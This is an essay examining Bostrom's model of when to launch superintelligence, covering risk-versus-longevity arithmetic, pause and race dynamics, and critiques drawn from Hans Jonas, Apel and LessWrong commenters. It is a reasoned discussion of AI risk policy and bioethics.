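Bostrom starts with a choice between launching a superintelligence now and never launching one. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives people a longer life on average when

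(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%.

The limit depends on how much life people gain. If success added only 20 years to the 40 they would otherwise live, the limit would be 1 − 40 ÷ 60, or 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, it would be 67 per cent.

This result counts only against a permanent ban, which hardly anyone wants. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They could accept his arithmetic and still oppose a launch under present conditions, which they think would almost certainly kill everyone. For most people the harder question is how long to wait.

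### When another year of waiting pays

Bostrom's next model assumes that safety research makes a launch less dangerous each year. Suppose the risk is now 20 per cent.

1. If people wait a year, the risk falls, and everyone who survives the year has a better chance of the long life.
2. But some people die during the year. At a death rate of 1 in 40, which is how Bostrom represents 40 remaining years, that is 2.5 per cent of them.
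3. Each of those people would have had an 80 per cent chance of the long life if the launch had gone ahead. The loss is 2.5% × 0.8, or 2 percentage points.

So waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by more than about 2 percentage points a year. In general, people should wait while the risk of catastrophe falls each year by more than the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance of success. The rule is approximate because it ignores the small benefit of living through the year of waiting.

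Bostrom's exact formula for the best delay in years is

(1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) ÷ (*m* − *n*)],

where *p* is the risk today, *m* the present death rate and *n* the death rate after success. The speed of safety progress is *r*, which is 0.105 if research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. If the figure in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

The table gives some of Bostrom's results. The last column applies his formula to an annual death rate of 0.76 per cent, which equals 170,000 deaths a day among 8.2 billion people.

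| Risk today | Share of the risk removed each year | Best delay at Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) | Best delay at today's death rate (0.76%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 11 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.3 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 20 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.7 years |

In this model, both very fast and very slow progress in safety research favour an early launch. If research removes half the risk each year, the risk is soon low enough to launch. If it removes only a hundredth, waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime.

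The difference between the last two columns comes from how Bostrom models death. He gives everyone the same 1-in-40 chance of dying each year. But most deaths come late in life, so the average person can have 40 years left and still be very likely to survive the next ten. At today's death rate and a 20 per cent risk, waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls by about 0.6 percentage points a year, less than a third of the fall needed under Bostrom's figure.

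The eleven-year delay is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. If the death rate were a steady 1 per cent a year, the delay would be 8.6 years, still far more than eight months. The correction also matters less if people are impatient for a better life as well as a longer one. When Bostrom makes life after success twice as good and discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, his formula gives a delay of zero in this case, and using today's death rate raises it to only 2.4 years.

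None of these delays removes the danger. After the eleven-year delay in the table, launching superintelligence would still carry a 6 per cent chance of killing everyone.

### Fast at first, then a short pause

Bostrom distinguishes the time it takes to build a system capable of becoming a superintelligence from any pause between building it and deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their work. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then take longer to deploy it fully.

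In Bostrom's main scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first few months and 25 per cent a year for the next twelve months, after which progress slows. If such a system existed today with a 20 per cent risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. If developers would normally need five years to build it, the best course in his model would be to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

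These figures depend on the burst of safety progress, for which there is no direct evidence because nobody has built the system. Even with the burst, the risk falls only from 20 to about 10 per cent by the end of the pause, the level at which Scher and colleagues would prohibit the launch.

Bostrom also considers tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 to 5.1 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the delay from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

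That willingness is doubtful if several developers arrive at about the same time. Bostrom says that today's leader is only a few months ahead, which is less than his 1.3-year pause. The leader would therefore need its rivals to pause too, and a race makes that harder to arrange. Matthew Rendall, who repaired Jonas's rule by making the loss of humanity finite, has since written about such a race with Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), they argue that an American attempt to reach superintelligence first could end in a rival's victory, a war or the loss of human control. They think it would encourage developers to neglect safety, and they see no sign yet that China is set on racing to superintelligence.

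So the two parts of Bostrom's advice conflict unless governments agree on the pause before the race ends. The advice also assumes that developers can keep the finished system contained while they study it. Scher and colleagues do not want to rely on that assumption. Their treaty would stop development before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research, because such a system might produce a superintelligence within months or a few years.

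### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom gives fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits. For example, if governments pause too early and it seems to achieve nothing, they may refuse to pause later, when a pause would help more. People who call for a pause and don't get one may also lose credibility if no disaster follows.

A pause that covers only some AI work creates other dangers. Work may move to less careful countries or into secret programmes. If the pause exempts national security, work may move into the military, where there is less public oversight. And if engineers keep improving chips and algorithms while large training runs are banned, AI may advance suddenly when the ban ends, before anyone has had practice with the systems in between.

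The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues deals with several of these problems by tracking chips, restricting research on algorithms and seeking to include every country. But more complete controls also increase two other dangers on Bostrom's list, a slide towards totalitarian government and a temporary pause that becomes permanent. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course carries more.

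Bostrom thinks a pause would do the least harm if the leading developer used up its lead on safety work. Such a pause would need no new regulator and would end when a competitor caught up. A lead of a few months, however, would allow only a short pause.

On the forum LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, one reader objected that many items on the list describe failed pauses, and so are reasons to design a better one. That is true of secret programmes and badly drafted rules. But governments can only attempt a pause, so they have to consider how the attempt might turn out. A pause that becomes permanent would also be a danger even if it worked as planned.

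### If people do not live for 1,400 years

Bostrom's short delays depend heavily on how many years of life people would gain. For a 20 per cent risk, his formula gives a delay of eight months if success adds 1,360 years. If success added only 20 years, the delay would be almost eleven years, with his death rate unchanged.

People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Bostrom allows for this with a curve from health economics, which on its own lowers the 97 per cent limit only to about 93 per cent. Someone who thinks 1,400 years is only twice as good as 40 should accept at most a 50 per cent risk. Bostrom rejects the idea that about seventy years is enough for anyone. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds of whom would trade at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Their answers show that very old people want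 to go on living, but not that anyone would risk everyone's life for another thousand years.

The economist Charles Jones found a similar sensitivity in his 2024 paper *The A.I. Dilemma*. By Bostrom's account, Jones models a planner who can run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and who must decide when to switch it off. The best time to do so depends greatly on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer.

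Suppose, for example, that the AI raises incomes by 10 per cent a year at a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, and that a year of life is worth six times a year's income at the start. The planner should run the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's income, because beyond that point a 1 per cent chance of losing everything outweighs 10 per cent more income.

- If each doubling of income is equally valuable, the planner runs the AI for 40 years. People become about 55 times richer, and the total risk of extinction is 33 per cent.
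- If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent.

Jones also found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if the AI reduces death rates. This agrees with Bostrom and means the case for accepting a large risk rests mainly on longer lives, not on greater wealth.

Superintelligence may not be the only way to lengthen lives. Bostrom says that if ordinary medicine or more limited AI were about to slow ageing dramatically, it might make sense to wait fifty years, since most people now alive would live to benefit. One LessWrong reader fairly complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely this is, although he models the pace of safety research in detail. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, but that AI might speed it up before anyone builds a superintelligence.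 If it does, that is a reason to delay launching one.

The average can also hide who benefits. Another reader imagined that only 3,000 billionaires get the long life, which would add about four hours to the average. But if 0.75 per cent of people gained 1,400 years and everyone else kept their 40, launching at a 20 per cent risk would come out ahead in the model because it would raise average life expectancy, even though more than 99 per cent of people would have shorter expected lives. Bostrom considers giving extra weight to the worst off. He thinks this favours an earlier launch because the old, the sick and the poor have least to lose, but that holds only if they get the treatment.

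The model also doesn't include any outcome worse than death. A commenter called cousin_it thought that people who got a superintelligence to obey them might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that is at all likely, people should accept less risk than Bostrom's figures suggest.

### Eight months or ten million years

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion when he counted later generations. Bostrom (2003) estimated that every second of delay in settling space loses the potential for more than ten trillion human lives. He argued that this favours safety over speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, raising the chance of doing so by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of that time. Reducing the risk of extinction by that amount would therefore justify a delay of over 10 million years.

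In the less famous last part of the same paper, Bostrom wrote that someone who holds the person-affecting view should put more emphasis on speed, since people now alive will benefit only if advanced technology arrives before they die. The 2026 paper works out that remark in detail without withdrawing the earlier conclusion, which rested on a different view of who matters.

Binder's earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) applies the waiting rule to a case where later generations count. The yearly chance that something other than AI ends humanity then replaces the death rate as the reason not to wait. The Stern Review's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of extinction per century comes to about 0.1 per cent a year. If the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, people should wait between 28 and 29 years and launch when the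 risk is about 1 per cent. The delay is long but far shorter than 10 million years, because safety research eventually has little risk left to remove. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

Much of the criticism on LessWrong was about Bostrom's choice of the person-affecting view. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have bet humanity's survival on slim hopes of immortality. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the view as a complete ethics, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible ethics. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving all possible future people.

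Bostrom is probably right about governments, but his model needs the stronger assumption that humanity's continuation matters only insofar as it affects people now alive. A supporter of the paper pointed to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, asked in the most straightforward way, did not consider extinction uniquely bad. But someone who doesn't consider extinction uniquely bad can still give up something to prevent it.

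In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader who used the model behind Bostrom's table reported that if people gave up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, the eight-month delay would become 11 years. They could still expect to live for another 1,008 years. The shortest delays in the table therefore suit only people who would give up almost nothing for the future of humanity.

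### Patients who refuse the operation

People alive today also care about things that a count of healthy years omits. Jan Kulveit, another LessWrong commenter, mentioned that people want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that love for children favours waiting but love for ageing parents favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel out. He left concern for the world's survival to an analysis he has not yet written.

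The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom replaces what people want with what would supposedly be good for them. He thinks most people would reject even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom has none to show that they would accept 20 per cent. Häggström is most troubled that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He grants that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

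In his reply to Kulveit, Bostrom pointed out that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but may still want someone to analyse the risks. He thinks the analysis is useful no matter who should decide, and says it does not by itself support any policy. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery comparison also suggests that humanity is a single patient with a single interest.

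In Bostrom's model, the best launch date differs from person to person. If the launch carries a 20 per cent risk, a frail woman with a 10 per cent chance of dying this year should want to wait only if that risk is falling by about 8 percentage points a year. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that superintelligence is supposed to give her, so she should wait as long as research is making the launch any safer, unless she expects life afterwards to be much better. Two hospital patients could each choose their own date for an operation, but superintelligence would have one launch date for both women. An early launch would make the younger woman take a risk for the older one's benefit, and a late launch would leave the older woman to die before it happened.

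## Jonas's answer that progress is optional

A late launch of superintelligence would leave the older woman to die. Jonas answered a complaint much like hers in "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects" (1969), ten years before his book on responsibility. He argued that a society does not have to conquer disease as fast as it can, and may accept slower medical progress to protect the people on whom researchers experiment.

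### What a society can afford

In 1966 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher described 22 American experiments that had harmed people who did not understand the risks, or did not know they were taking part. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences then invited Jonas to speak at a conference on such research in September 1968. According to Palmieri's *Treating the Body as a Thing*, Jonas was also answering Beecher, who wanted doctors to count irreversibly comatose patients as dead, which would let surgeons use their organs. Beecher thought society "can ill afford" to discard those organs.

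Jonas asked what a society really cannot afford. An outline of the essay in Queensborough Community College's *Human Experimentation* gives his answer: it can afford to lose members through death, provided deaths do not far outnumber births, but it cannot afford a single miscarriage of justice. His case against haste in medicine goes roughly like this:

1. A society must avert disasters, but it has no duty to keep improving a condition it can live with.
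2. Medical research mostly brings improvement, so medical progress is a noble goal but an optional one.
3. Slower progress against disease would not threaten society, but the loss of its moral values would.
4. If researchers can go faster only by violating those values, they should go more slowly.

Jonas wrote that "progress is an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment", and that there is nothing sacred about its tempo. He added that a ruthless pursuit of science could make "its most dazzling triumphs not worth having". He thought that later generations have a right to "an unplundered planet" but not to "new miracle cures", and that people living now do not wrong them if nobody has conquered arthritis by then, "unless by sheer neglect".

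Jonas qualified this argument by saying that research might have to slow down but should not be crippled. He asked researchers to begin with volunteers who understood an experiment and made its purpose their own, starting with scientists, and to turn to less suitable people only when there were too few such volunteers. He also accepted that normal rules can be set aside in an epidemic, because society may be in danger.

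### Does the argument carry over to AI?

Jonas was writing about a conflict between patients who would gain from research and people whom researchers would use. If the cancer model could escape and kill people everywhere, then everyone alive is in effect a subject of the company's experiment, even though the company does not seem to be using anyone. Hardly any of these people have volunteered, so Jonas's argument applies more strongly here than to an ordinary drug trial, where a few dozen people are at least asked for their consent.

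Jonas's favourite solution, that researchers experiment on themselves, is not available for AI. When the American President's Council on Bioethics discussed his essay in 2002 (transcript, *Toward a "Richer Bioethics" 4*), the psychiatrist Paul McHugh recalled two Johns Hopkins doctors who had done this. Jesse Lazear died in the research on yellow fever, and the surgeon William Halsted became addicted to cocaine while testing it as an anaesthetic. AI engineers could volunteer too, but like the volunteers on Fuller's research ships, they could not consent for anyone else.

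If nobody is in danger, Jonas's argument gives no reason for delay. Learning the piano is optional, but a government would still need a reason to forbid it. Similarly, a government might break no duty by failing to fund cancer research, yet still wrong patients by stopping a company from doing it. The reason for banning the cancer model has to come from a well-grounded forecast of disaster. The 1969 essay can, however, be used to answer patients who say that society owes them the fastest possible progress, whatever the danger to other people.

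### A death toll that never stops

At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. If a new virus killed that many, governments would declare an emergency. A critic can fairly ask why the same number of ordinary deaths should not also count as an emergency.

By Jonas's test, steady deaths from disease do not threaten society, because births make up for them and social life goes on. A new virus can threaten it by spreading so fast that hospitals collapse and people stop going to work. Suddenness matters to him only as a sign that society may not cope. This answer seems inadequate, because smallpox killed people steadily for centuries without ending society, yet few people would call its eradication optional.

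Jonas has a better reply, which is that the rules a government adopts in an emergency are meant to end. Deaths from cancer, heart disease and old age have never stopped, so if they were grounds for suspending the normal rules, those rules would never have been in force. The researchers whom Beecher criticised could have pleaded the same emergency for all 22 experiments. A huge and permanent death toll is therefore a reason to spend far more on medicine, but it does not entitle anyone to risk other people's lives.

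Some research is also needed just to keep what people already have. Bacteria develop resistance to antibiotics, so if scientists stopped looking for new ones, infections that doctors can now cure would become deadly again. By Jonas's own first premise, a society must do this research. If scientists could find the new drugs in time only by using an advanced AI, building it would also count as averting disaster.

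### When the benefit is a cure

Whether a cure averts a harm or confers a benefit depends on the baseline. A cure for pancreatic cancer is an improvement if the baseline is society as it is today, but it averts a catastrophe if the baseline is the patient's life before she fell ill. Leon Kass, who chaired the President's Council, noted that Jonas placed medical research between averting a harm and promoting a good, though closer to promoting a good.

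The classification also changes over time. Nobody could have had a right to insulin before scientists learned to extract it, but a government that took it away from diabetics now would kill them. Jonas can accept this, but people may still have had a duty to look for insulin before it was available.

He later came close to admitting such a duty. In a 1991 lecture in Amsterdam, he said that civilisation has a duty to fight premature death throughout the world and its causes, including hunger, disease and war. For diseases with no treatment, that seems to require research. His two statements are compatible if the goal of research is obligatory and only its pace is optional. The remark about "sheer neglect" already suggested this.

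Daniel Callahan, a pioneer of bioethics whom Palmieri quotes, defends Jonas along these lines. He denies that Jonas was an enemy of research, and says Jonas held only that losing a little time to safeguards was necessary to protect research subjects. On this reading, society owes patients a serious effort to cure them, but may not endanger others to speed up that effort.

This claim is more modest than the claim that progress is optional, and easier to defend. It also gives patients more to hold a government to. The sacrifice Callahan has in mind is small and protects particular people. A thirty-year ban on advanced AI would sacrifice far more than the safeguards of the 1960s did, so its supporters need to show that it reduces the danger enough to justify that, not just that nobody has a right to a miracle.

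### Patients who want the untested drug

At the President's Council, Janet Rowley objected that Jonas's analysis left out desperate patients. Her colleagues at the University of Chicago treated cancer and leukaemia, and she said that people who had tried every standard treatment were often the ones asking most insistently for something new. Doctors owed much of their success against childhood leukaemia to such patients.

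The philosopher Alfonso Gómez-Lobo replied that Jonas had allowed for patients whom the tried treatments have failed, since giving such a patient an untried one does not count as experimenting on her. So Jonas need not object if a dying woman takes a barely tested drug that an AI designed, though he would object if the developers used her desperation as a reason to endanger people who had not consented.

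Gilbert Meilaender, a theologian on the council, worried about the patient: "nobody is handier than the desperate man". The lawyer Rebecca Dresser cited a review of the earliest-stage trials of cancer drugs, which put the chance of any direct benefit at 4 to 6 per cent. A shrunken tumour alone could count as a benefit. Many participants still believed that the trial would help them, a confusion of research with treatment that bioethicists call the therapeutic misconception.

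Patients who want faster AI may be making a similar mistake. Someone with two years to live will probably not benefit from a drug that a new model discovers tomorrow, since even rentosertib needs more than a decade to get from target to pharmacy. Her wishes still matter, because future patients would benefit, and Rowley's patients often wanted to help them too. But the long wait makes it less accurate to picture a government withholding a cure from a person in a hospital bed.

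Jonas called progress optional, but he granted that slow progress is "grievous" to those whose disease nobody has conquered yet. "Optional" describes what society has undertaken to do, and it would be a cruel word to use with a patient waiting for a cure, because the cure is what matters most to her. An official could honestly tell her that other people's lives also count and that those people have not agreed to the risk. She may reject this, and she will have been right to if the forecast of disaster turns out to be badly founded.

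Arthur Schafer, a Canadian philosopher, criticised the essay in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 1983, focusing on the recruitment of patients. He asked whether people who are ill and suffering can give free and informed consent, and whether doctors who enrol their own patients can serve both the patient and the research.

Ten years later, in the same journal, Fethe's *Beyond voluntary consent* defended half of Jonas's position. Fethe agreed that people have no moral or social duty to volunteer for medical experiments, except in widespread medical emergencies. But he rejected the idea that researchers should prefer volunteers who identify with the project. He thought this added little to free and informed consent and might make it less valid.

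A volunteer who believes passionately in a cause may play down its dangers or feel unable to withdraw. This is a useful warning for AI, because the people who identify most closely with the goal of superintelligence include those building it. Their willingness to run the risk is weak evidence that someone with no stake in the project would accept it.

### Would a much longer life be worth having?

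The benefit in Bostrom's calculation is mostly extra centuries of life, and Jonas doubted that these would be a benefit. He made the case in the Amsterdam lecture, "The Burden and Blessing of Mortality", which he published in 1992 and which appeared in Portuguese in 2009 as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade*. He argued that although the constant possibility of death is a burden for living things, it is a blessing that they must eventually die.

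Jonas's first reason concerns humanity as a whole. Borrowing the term "natality" from Hannah Arendt, he argued that civilisation depends on newcomers who see the world for the first time and ask questions that older people have stopped asking. He thought that on a crowded planet, the old have to die to make room for them.

If the population stays at 8.2 billion, longer lives mean fewer children. When people live for 80 years, about 100 million children are born each year, and a quarter of all people are under 20. If people lived for 1,400 years, only about 6 million could be born each year, and roughly one person in 70 would be under 20. A country the size of Portugal would have about 150,000 children and teenagers.

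The second reason concerns the individual. Jonas recalled the Struldbruggs in *Gulliver's Travels*, who never die but grow ever more decrepit. He thought their decrepitude made Swift's case too easy, so he imagined people who keep their bodily vigour. Their minds could still hold only so much. They would have to either lose their past, and with it their identity, or live in the past and have no real present. He offered his own old age as an example. He could still be moved by the works he had grown old with, but the art of the time was foreign to him.

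A critic can use the first half of the lecture against this, where Jonas explains that an organism stays the same individual while it exchanges all its matter. If a biologist examined an animal after a long interval and found the same particles, she would conclude that it was dead. If a body can survive having all its matter gradually replaced, perhaps a person can survive having her memories gradually replaced. Most people of eighty have forgotten nearly everything they did at ten, and nobody thinks they have ceased to exist.

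Jonas may also have blamed experience for an effect of ageing. Old people are often less open to new art, but nobody knows whether this comes from having lived a long time or from having an ageing brain. If a treatment kept brains young, people of 300 might be as curious as students. There would still be a shortage of newcomers, which is his better argument. But on that argument, people should give up years of life for the sake of human creativity, and in 1969 he had insisted that neither society nor posterity is entitled to anyone's body. He could reply that declining to develop a treatment takes nothing from anybody, but that reply is harder to make once the treatment exists.

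In *La carga que nos hace sentir*, Gutierro Carrasco (2026) extends the argument to oppose the hope of technological immortality, following Jonas in treating finitude as the basis of responsibility and meaning rather than a defect for engineers to correct. However, in Jonas's account, life is urgent because death is always possible. People who had stopped ageing could still die in accidents, as they do in Bostrom's model, so they would still live under the condition that Jonas thought made life matter.

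The lecture does not support holding back the cancer model. Jonas says that death is a blessing only after a full life, and that in many countries a full life is still a rare exception. His argument that death makes room for the young therefore does not apply to a woman of forty with cancer. But if he is right about the extra centuries, superintelligence would have much less to offer, and Bostrom's short delays would become longer.

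### Utopian hopes and ordinary science

Remarks like these have given Jonas a reputation for opposing progress as such. The Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* describes him as asking people to give up "utopian dreams of human mastery over the conditions of life". This is a narrower demand than asking them to give up science. Jonas needed science to forecast the effects of technology, and he wanted medical research to continue.

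Jonas's main target was the Marxist philosopher Ernst Bloch. The German title of Jonas's book, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (*The Principle of Responsibility*), is a reply to Bloch's *The Principle of Hope*. Bloch hoped that humanity would fulfil a potential it had not yet realised. Jonas thought that people with such hopes were apt to treat existing humanity as a preliminary stage, and so to risk it for something better. On this view, a chemist who looks for a treatment for arthritis does nothing wrong, but someone who would accept a 20 per cent chance of extinction to abolish ageing is reasoning in the way Jonas feared, even if her forecast of the benefits is correct.

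The distinction is not always clear. People in 1800 might have thought it utopian to expect nearly all children to survive to adulthood, as they now do in rich countries. Whether a hope is dangerous in Jonas's sense depends more on what people are prepared to risk for it than on how ambitious it is. Parents who hoped for vaccines did not have to risk humanity's existence to get them.

### Apel and the need for social progress

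Karl-Otto Apel, who based ethics on the conditions of fair argument, agreed with Jonas that technology had brought humanity to a crisis but thought that Jonas had asked for too little. Apel (1987) tried to come to terms with Jonas's principle in *The problem of a macroethic of responsibility to the future*. He asked in the title of another essay, which Eva Buddeberg cites in Nielsen-Sikora and Gordon's collection, whether responsibility now means only preservation and self-restraint, or still also the liberation and realisation of humanity.

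Apel answered that people cannot preserve humanity without social progress. If the rich survived an ecological collapse behind walls while everyone else starved, humanity would still exist, but hardly in a form that anyone should want to preserve. Jonas means the word "genuine" to exclude such outcomes, but unlike Apel, he offers no procedure for deciding what it requires. Lima explains in *O princípio responsabilidade de Hans Jonas e a crítica de Karl-Otto Apel* that Apel found problems in applying Jonas's principle and grounded responsibility in a community of people who argue with one another.

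In an essay that Benhabib and Dallmayr (1990) included in *The Communicative Ethics Controversy*, Apel distinguished dangerous utopias from necessary ones and added a "heuristics of hope" to the heuristics of fear. He considered rule by experts a dangerous utopia because planners who steer a society by predicting people's behaviour treat them as objects. He instead proposed long-term planning in which everyone affected is repeatedly consulted and asked to agree, though he admitted that this looks utopian too.

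Buddeberg prefers Apel's approach but defends Jonas in a footnote. She argues that survival has to come first, because if the world ended nobody would need any other ethics. Once the danger was over, Jonas would surely ask for more than preservation. Even before then, he wanted rich regions to share their wealth with poorer ones, by consent if possible and by force if necessary, so he was hardly defending things as they were.

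This defence is weak because the danger may never end. Jonas expected people to keep their new powers permanently, along with the uncertainty those powers bring. If social progress has to wait until humanity is safe, it may never happen. A better defence would be that some social progress helps humanity survive, and is therefore a duty on Jonas's own terms.

A worldwide halt in AI, for example, would require governments to trust one another's inspectors, and poor countries would have little reason to join if rich ones kept the best existing medical AI systems to themselves. Sharing those systems fairly might do as much to hold the agreement together as tracking the chips. But Apel's objection doesn't support a company that wants to go faster. He meant progress toward giving everyone a greater say in decisions that affect them all, and a company that launched a superintelligence without asking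 would have made the largest such decision alone.
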